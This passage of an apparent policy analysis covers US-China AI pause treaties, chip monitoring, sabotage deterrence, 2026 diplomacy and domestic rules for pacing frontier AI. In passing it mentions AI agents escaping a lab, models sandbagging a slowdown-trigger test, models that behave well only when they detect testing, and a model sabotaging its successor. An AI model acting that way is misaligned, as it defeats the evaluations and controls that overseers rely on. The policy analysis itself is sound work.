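The advantage disappears after 18.9 months, when the window is down to 6.9 months. From then on, both countries could still deter a breakout, but neither would consider it worthwhile. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but dangerously slow a year later, when a cheat would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

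If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold for at least 31.8 months of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. By then, a country that cheated would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

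### Ways to make an agreement last longer

The simplest way to keep the window open would be to stop adding chips. If compute didn't grow, a secret project started in the second year would be no faster than one started on the first day. Neither proposal goes that far, though one commenter on *AI 2040* preferred a version that tightly limits the chip supply and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years.

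Tracking the chips should also help a great deal. In Gan's game, a cheat can secretly run its whole normal programme, which would be very hard if inspectors were watching 98.5% of its chips. Suppose China normally used half its chips for capability research, but now hid the other 1.5% and used only those. It would have 3% of its normal research compute, and under Gan's square-root rule its own research would run at about 17% of normal speed. The follower in the earlier example, which needed 12 months to catch a halted leader, would then need about two years if it could still copy as quickly as before, and nearly six years if copying slowed by the same proportion. China could also seize the monitored data centres and use all its chips, but the United States would notice at once.

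The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so they would be willing to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on what each country expects to win. Gan assumes that they share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower has less reason to cooperate, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months, compared with 25.7 months if the leader would get 45%. An American government that wanted a long pause might therefore have to offer China more than a permanent second place, as the shared ceiling in Plan A does.

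An agreement is harder to keep when the follower is good at research. If copying supplied 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the agreement would last 2.5 months, because the follower could catch up faster. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, no agreement would be possible without cheaper monitoring. The success of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that China may be closer to these cases than to Gan's main one. That possibility makes early work on verification more valuable, since the two countries will need better monitoring if their AI industries become more alike.

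### Where the game is weakest

A 32% chance of getting caught means 68% of breakouts would succeed. This is acceptable if nobody attempts one, but governments can misjudge their chances or want victory more than Gan assumes. If a government privately valued a successful breakout at 4 points instead of 3.2, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 50% to deter it.

Both countries could do more monitoring than the minimum, but not much more. If each used its whole gain of 1.5 points for monitoring at the start of the pause, about 51% of breakouts would still succeed. To bring that down to 10%, each unit of monitoring would have to use at least 71% fewer points.

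The benefit of the pause depends even more on what happens after it. With a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower also finishes its takeoff, having done less safety research, the chance is 79%. The United States therefore needs China to do more safety research too, which is another reason to include that research in the terms of an agreement.

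The threat to restart the race may also not be credible. In the game, racing has a 40% chance of catastrophe, while in Gan's full takeoff model the chance is 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join the race, and its rival would know this. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

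The game may also be too pessimistic because Gan assumes that a country loses its position once its rival passes it. In his takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. A breakout is worth attempting only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as break into the leader's networks.

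Nobody has measured the value of victory or the cost of monitoring, so 18.9 months is not a reliable estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more dependable, because it follows from the growth of compute and appears in every version of the game that has a window.

### Inspection and secrets

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but inspections can also endanger the country being inspected. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because the transparency that reassures a rival can also help it attack. An inspector who checks that a data centre isn't training a banned model might also learn the centre's location, its defences and which military systems depend on it.

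The objection is serious because, in the game, each country is only 0.64 points better off cooperating than racing when the pause begins. If exposing secrets were as bad as losing 0.3 points, the agreement would end after 12 months instead of 18.9, and at 0.65 points neither country would sign.

Earlier treaties solved part of the problem. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Most countries without nuclear weapons tell international inspectors how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the inspectors check these accounts with measurements and surveillance, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

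Counting chips exposes relatively little sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This needs no new technology, but it doesn't show what the chips are used for.

Inspectors could check what an operator declared without reading everything by attaching devices that record the traffic between chips as short digital fingerprints. They could later repeat a small sample of the work on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match the declaration. The hardware company Amodo is building a trial version on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo hopes to supply such equipment. A system that works on one rack may not withstand a government determined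 to defeat it.

If neither side trusted the devices, the two countries could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. This would expose much less than watching the chips run, but Barnett considers it a last resort because it would also end their useful work.

Military data centres are the hardest to verify. A government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it has nothing to hide, and then the rival can't rule out a secret project there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving that no such project exists among the main challenges. The two countries could exempt a few military sites from the agreement if both knew that those sites held few chips, but someone would again have to count the chips.

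Plan A reduces commercial secrecy by making most research public. This lets outsiders check a company's work, but it also helps a follower copy that work. If openness doubled the rate of diffusion in the 12-month example, the follower would catch a halted leader in about eight months, which would shorten the response window. The shorter window might be worth accepting if openness also made secret projects much easier to detect.

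Some Americans object to chip tracking because of what their own government might do with it. Alexander rejects the comparison with a surveillance state in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Both proposals would not affect home computers, since hardly anybody owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But Scher and colleagues warn that if methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those. The fear of surveillance is therefore more reasonable for an agreement lasting decades than for one lasting a few years.

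### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how countries could restrain each other without an agreement. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. A country that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

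Sabotage could also support an agreement. In Gan's game, a country caught cheating still gets a payoff of 1.0, because it is back in the race. If sabotage cut that payoff to 0.4, a 25% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter cheating, instead of 32%. Scher and colleagues include disrupting a violator's projects among their enforcement measures.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that everybody can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. The rivals would have to agree where the line was, or at least guess it correctly. They would also need good intelligence about each other's projects, so deterrence would still require monitoring.

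Critics such as Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government would carry out the threat. The threat wouldn't restrain China if Beijing doubted it too, and an attack by Washington could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. A cyberattack is less provocative than a bomb, but it might delay a well-protected project by only a few weeks.

Either country might also attack because it wrongly concludes that the other is about to win. If the chance of this is 5% each year, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is about 40%. Fear of sabotage would encourage both countries to hide their data centres, making an inspection agreement harder to reach later.

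### What the governments have agreed

The written commitments so far are small. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting. The commitment doesn't cover military uses of AI beyond that decision, and neither country can verify that the other is keeping it.

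Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held their second meeting of 2026 in Washington in September. The White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would also begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The dialogue is about risks and benefits, and the announcements do not limit chips or training.

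Trump's remarks soon afterwards were less cooperative. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September he said of working with China on AI, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He announced the White House Accord with American companies at about the same time, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both on 2 October.

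The remarks don't cancel the September announcement, because two countries can warn each other about accidents without governing AI together. But the remarks show how far Trump was from accepting the enforced tie in Plan A. Xi sounded more cautious and said that AI must develop under human control. Caution is also easier for the leader of the country that is behind, since a joint limit would restrain the United States more.

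The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if both leaders said it, they may have meant different things, since American officials and Anthropic couldn't agree on what human involvement in a weapon required.

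The incident channel could still help if AI agents escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American computers, because a quick warning might stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an act of war. It would be useless against a breakout, since a cheating country wouldn't report itself. Scher and colleagues propose starting with such confidence-building and transparency measures and moving towards a full agreement in stages. Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

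A more ambitious deal would also have to survive American politics. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A relies on a president who can quickly command private laboratories, reorganise their data centres and bind the country for a decade, though Congress and the courts could block much of this. A deal made in 2029 would have to outlast at least two presidential elections before 2040. Beijing has seen the United States reverse itself quickly before, when Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after his predecessor agreed to it.

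## Rules for choosing between speed and caution

A treaty with China may never come, or may collapse within a few years. In the meantime, the United States has to decide which safety measures to adopt and how much speed to give up for them. Several groups have proposed ways to decide other than always racing or always stopping.

### Measures worth taking either way

A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI will become can start with measures it won't regret if the danger turns out to be small. IFP built its August 2026 report on this idea. It set five criteria for a policy:

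1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. It doesn't put the more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

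IFP makes 23 recommendations that it thinks meet these criteria. Many would give the government better information or more options later. For example, Congress would raise the budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to at least $84 million a year. Government and industry would jointly develop technology for checking what AI chips are doing, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide. Others would strengthen the country's defences, for example by spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new diseases, which would be worth having even if the next pandemic had nothing to do with AI.

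The weakness of this approach is that people with different fears regret different things. IFP also wants Congress to make it easier to build power stations and data centres, so that America keeps its lead. That is an obvious gain to someone who mainly fears China, but to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, it means more compute for the research that worries them. If China built just as fast in response, a joint pause would become harder to keep. In Gan's treaty game, an agreement that holds for 18.9 months when compute doubles every six months holds for only 10.9 months when compute doubles every three months.

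A government could also adopt all 23 recommendations without deciding when to slow down. IFP leaves open which kinds of automated research should slow, where the freed chips and researchers should go, whether the government should influence that choice, and how long officials have to decide.

### Deciding in advance when to slow down

IFP outlines how a slowdown should work if the country ever needs one. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety research and society's defences, or to serving customers and building new applications.

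IFP doesn't think the threshold has been reached, but it wants CAISI to write guidelines now so that companies and officials have a plan for the "day after" AI abilities start to grow explosively.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on an if-then rule. Someone who expects AI research to speed up only slightly can accept a strict threshold, because they don't expect anyone to cross it. Better defences can also raise the threshold. If hospitals and power companies could fix software flaws within hours, the country could tolerate a model that is better at finding them.

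The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' letter, contains a possible trigger: the point at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Group members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030.

The main danger is that officials recognise the trigger too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached it, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, if officials spent six months arguing over whether a model had crossed a limit on hacking, the newest models would be about 2.3 times as capable.

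Companies might also train a model to do badly on the test that triggers the slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. A government could start the slowdown sooner by making it automatic unless officials voted to stop it, but then a false alarm would do more damage.

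### Plans for different levels of political will

A threshold is useful only if somebody is willing to enforce it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh therefore sorts plans by who is committed to safety.

| Plan | Who is committed | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China | Agree to slow down, and verify it |
| B | The US government, without China | Build a lead of at least a year, then spend it on safety research |
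| C | One or more leading companies | Gather as much compute as they can, then slow down for safety later |
| D | A handful of employees | Work on safety inside companies that are racing |

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A and adds a Plan S, which would shut down advanced AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that *AI 2040*'s creators sympathise with Plan S but expect it to be unstable. He thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

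Marsh ranks Plan A far above Plan B, and Plan B above the other two. He thinks that, compared with Plan B, Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or a small group of people. He mainly objects that Plan B has no good ending. The United States could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it doesn't fully trust. China could see either coming and start a war. The two countries could still make a deal later, but by then there would be many more chips to find and much less trust.

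A government or company using the plans first has to judge who would act today, then follow the best plan available with that level of support. It should also look for steps that help under several plans and make a better one more likely. Marsh suggests a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors would need one under Plan A, and under Plan B it would help Washington judge how large its lead is. He also wants equipment that could limit a data centre to running approved models, so that enforcing a deal wouldn't require unplugging the chips.

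These fallbacks matter because the best plan probably won't happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan does happen.

Preparing for a worse plan can make a better one less likely. If the American government built a large lead for Plan B, it might decide it no longer needed a deal. But China might want a deal more if it saw that it was losing. Marsh says he can't tell which effect would be stronger.

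The list of plans also leaves out some possibilities. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that a frightened government might take over the AI companies. The plans are also of little use to people who don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone with that view should oppose Plan A, because its restrictions would then bring little benefit. IFP's criteria don't depend on a forecast, so they are more useful to those people.

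### Domestic rules for slowing down

If the US government wanted to slow its own companies, it would need rules that auditors could enforce. The AI Futures Project proposes four, starting with the simplest. It would choose only one of the middle two:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
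- **Reserved compute.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **A required model age.** Only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago may help with AI research.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, and the government sets a limit. To stay under it, a company needs a convincing safety case, meaning a detailed argument that its plans are safe enough.

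Reserving compute for safety research is difficult because it often looks like capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group would therefore start by requiring companies to reserve about 5% of their compute and raise the share once the system worked.

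The model-age rule is a stronger version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November. It lasts nine months, about 20 times as long. The public would get each model before companies used it to build the next one, and the wait would delay any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor. The rule has little effect if AI progress is slow, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research dramatically have less reason to oppose it.

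The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if the government runs it well. The ceiling rewards anything that makes a company safer, such as using a less efficient method that is easier to supervise, or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. But it depends the most on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Both would be harder under a rule about shares of compute.

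A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of about 1% a month for each of three companies, in an example where the total risk should come to about 40%. Over 18 months, three companies at that ceiling would have a 42% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the rule slowed development so that the same progress took 30 months, the chance would rise to 60%. To keep the chance at 40%, the government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6% a month.

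### Why the timing of a delay matters

A pacing rule can make the leading country's own AI safer while raising the overall risk of catastrophe. Gan compares several such rules in his takeoff model, where the leader follows a rule while a rival six months behind keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 80% to 97%. A model-age rule cuts the first figure to 68% and raises the second to 87%.

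Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff. The monthly danger is highest then, so the ceiling has the most effect. Models also improve fastest then, so an older model is furthest behind the newest one.

Delaying late is a problem when the rival copies the leader. While the leader waits, copying can bring the rival up to about the leader's level. If that level is 90 on a scale of 100 rather than 30, the rival's weaker safety research makes an accident much more likely. Catastrophes that start with the rival account for 13 percentage points of the total risk at full speed, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the model-age rule.

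| Rule for the leader | Risk of catastrophe anywhere if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model-age rule | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 94% |

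Reserving compute does much better than the ceiling because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. The table uses the AI Futures Project's split, which by Gan's formulas stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 33 and still keeps the leader ahead. In the table, the AI Futures Project's simplest option, a pause in which every chip serves customers, reduces the risk much less than a pause that uses the chips for safety, because it produces no safety research.

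The AI Futures Project argues that delay is most valuable late in a takeoff, when hurrying is most dangerous and researchers have smarter AI to help them with safety. This seems to contradict Gan. The argument is good if the rival also slows down or can't copy the leader, but Gan's is stronger if the rival is racing and copying. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, noting that more time at lower capability might be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

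Gan's result is mainly a warning about rules that don't adjust to the rival. The AI Futures Project would loosen its ceiling if China sped up, whereas the ceiling in Gan's model never changes. Gan's model also leaves out some of the benefits of a safety case, such as getting a company to withdraw a misaligned AI. The ceiling raises the risk only if the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both countries; otherwise the risk is 99% with or without the ceiling. Reserving compute lowers the risk in either case, so it is the safer choice for a government that doesn't know which assumption is right.

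### Applying the frameworks

The frameworks were designed for different purposes, but they can all be applied to the same decision. The table shows what each seems to imply for three policies that Washington could adopt now.

| Framework | Require outside testing before release | Halt automated AI research for six months | Sell advanced chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret measures | Yes, if the tests are quick and cover only severe risks | No, but prepare for it | No |
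| If-then thresholds | Yes, to find out whether a model has crossed one | Only after a model crosses one | Only if the chips couldn't help China cross one |
| Plans A to D | Yes, under any plan | Yes under Plan A; under Plan B, only when it is time to spend the lead | No under Plan B; unclear under Plan A |
| Domestic pacing rules | Yes, but test unreleased models too | Perhaps, as a stopgap | No, because it shortens the time available |

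### Outside testing before release

All four frameworks favour outside testing, largely because it delays research very little. IFP doesn't recommend a mandatory test, but a better-funded CAISI could run one.

The frameworks differ over which models to test. Testing before release protects the public from misuse and matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But the OpenAI agents that escaped in July were unreleased, so a test at release would have come too late. IFP notes that the laws in California and New York wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the incident. People who mainly fear loss of control should therefore want tests before a company starts using a model for its own research. Those tests would slow companies down more, because they would delay the research itself.

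A test also gives defenders limited time. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. If an American test holds back a dangerous model for a month, banks and software companies can use that month to fix their systems, but they can't assume that no other model will pose the same danger later.

The case for a mandatory test would be much weaker if models could reliably recognise when they were being tested and behave well only then, because the country would be accepting a delay for results it couldn't trust. It would also be weaker if each test took several months, since careful American companies would lose customers to foreign ones that didn't have to wait.

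### A six-month halt to automated AI research

The frameworks differ most on halting automated research. A halt today would fail at least two of IFP's criteria, because it would sacrifice a lot if the danger proved small and would put the United States at a disadvantage if China carried on. Some members of the AI Futures Project think slowing down aggressively now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They agree that the government should try milder slowdowns immediately, to learn how to run them.

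The amount of progress lost during the halt depends on how much AI is speeding up research, because human researchers would continue without AI's help. If AI makes them 10% faster, a six-month halt loses about two and a half weeks of progress. If AI makes them twice as fast, it loses three months, and if AI makes them ten times as fast, nearly five and a half. The halt therefore loses the least progress when there is least reason for it. When AI does most of the research, the same halt could use up most of a six-month lead over a rival that didn't depend on copying.

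Gan's comparison suggests that during a halt, companies should move the freed chips to safety research, not just to serving customers. If they had no plan for the chips, it would make more sense to delay the halt until a company found a specific fault, provided that the government had agreed in advance to act on it.

Good evidence that AI was about to take over most AI research would make the frameworks agree more. The if-then rule would then require a slowdown, and IFP's objection about the harm of a false alarm would be much weaker. Evidence that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models would also strengthen the case for an American slowdown, because China would slow down too. If Chinese labs could keep up their pace without American models, a long American halt would make sense only as part of an agreement.

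### Selling advanced chips to China

IFP opposes selling advanced chips to China. It estimates that the United States and its partners produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have only about 10 times as much to use. Gaps in the export controls, including those that let foreign factories make chips for Chinese front companies, account for most of the difference. IFP thinks that closing these gaps and tightening controls on chipmaking machines could raise the advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. It adds that because chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one that an American organisation can't use.

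The domestic pacing rules lead to the same answer, because they depend on having time before China catches up. In Gan's model, slowing the rival's own research by a quarter gives the leader time for a longer pause, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 29% to 24%. Selling chips would have the opposite effect.

An if-then rule could allow sales of weaker chips as long as Chinese models stayed well below a dangerous level. But the threshold would have to be cautious because, although the United States can tighten a rule on its own companies in a day, it can't take back chips it has already sold.

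Marsh is less certain than IFP because he can't tell whether a larger American lead would make a deal with China more or less likely. He also worries that the longer the two countries wait, the more of its own chips China will make, and the harder those will be for anyone else to count.

The answer on chip sales could therefore change if China offered real inspections in return. American chips in data centres that inspectors could visit might be less dangerous than Chinese chips that nobody could find. Approving sales without that condition would give China the compute and leave the United States with less to offer in exchange for inspections later.
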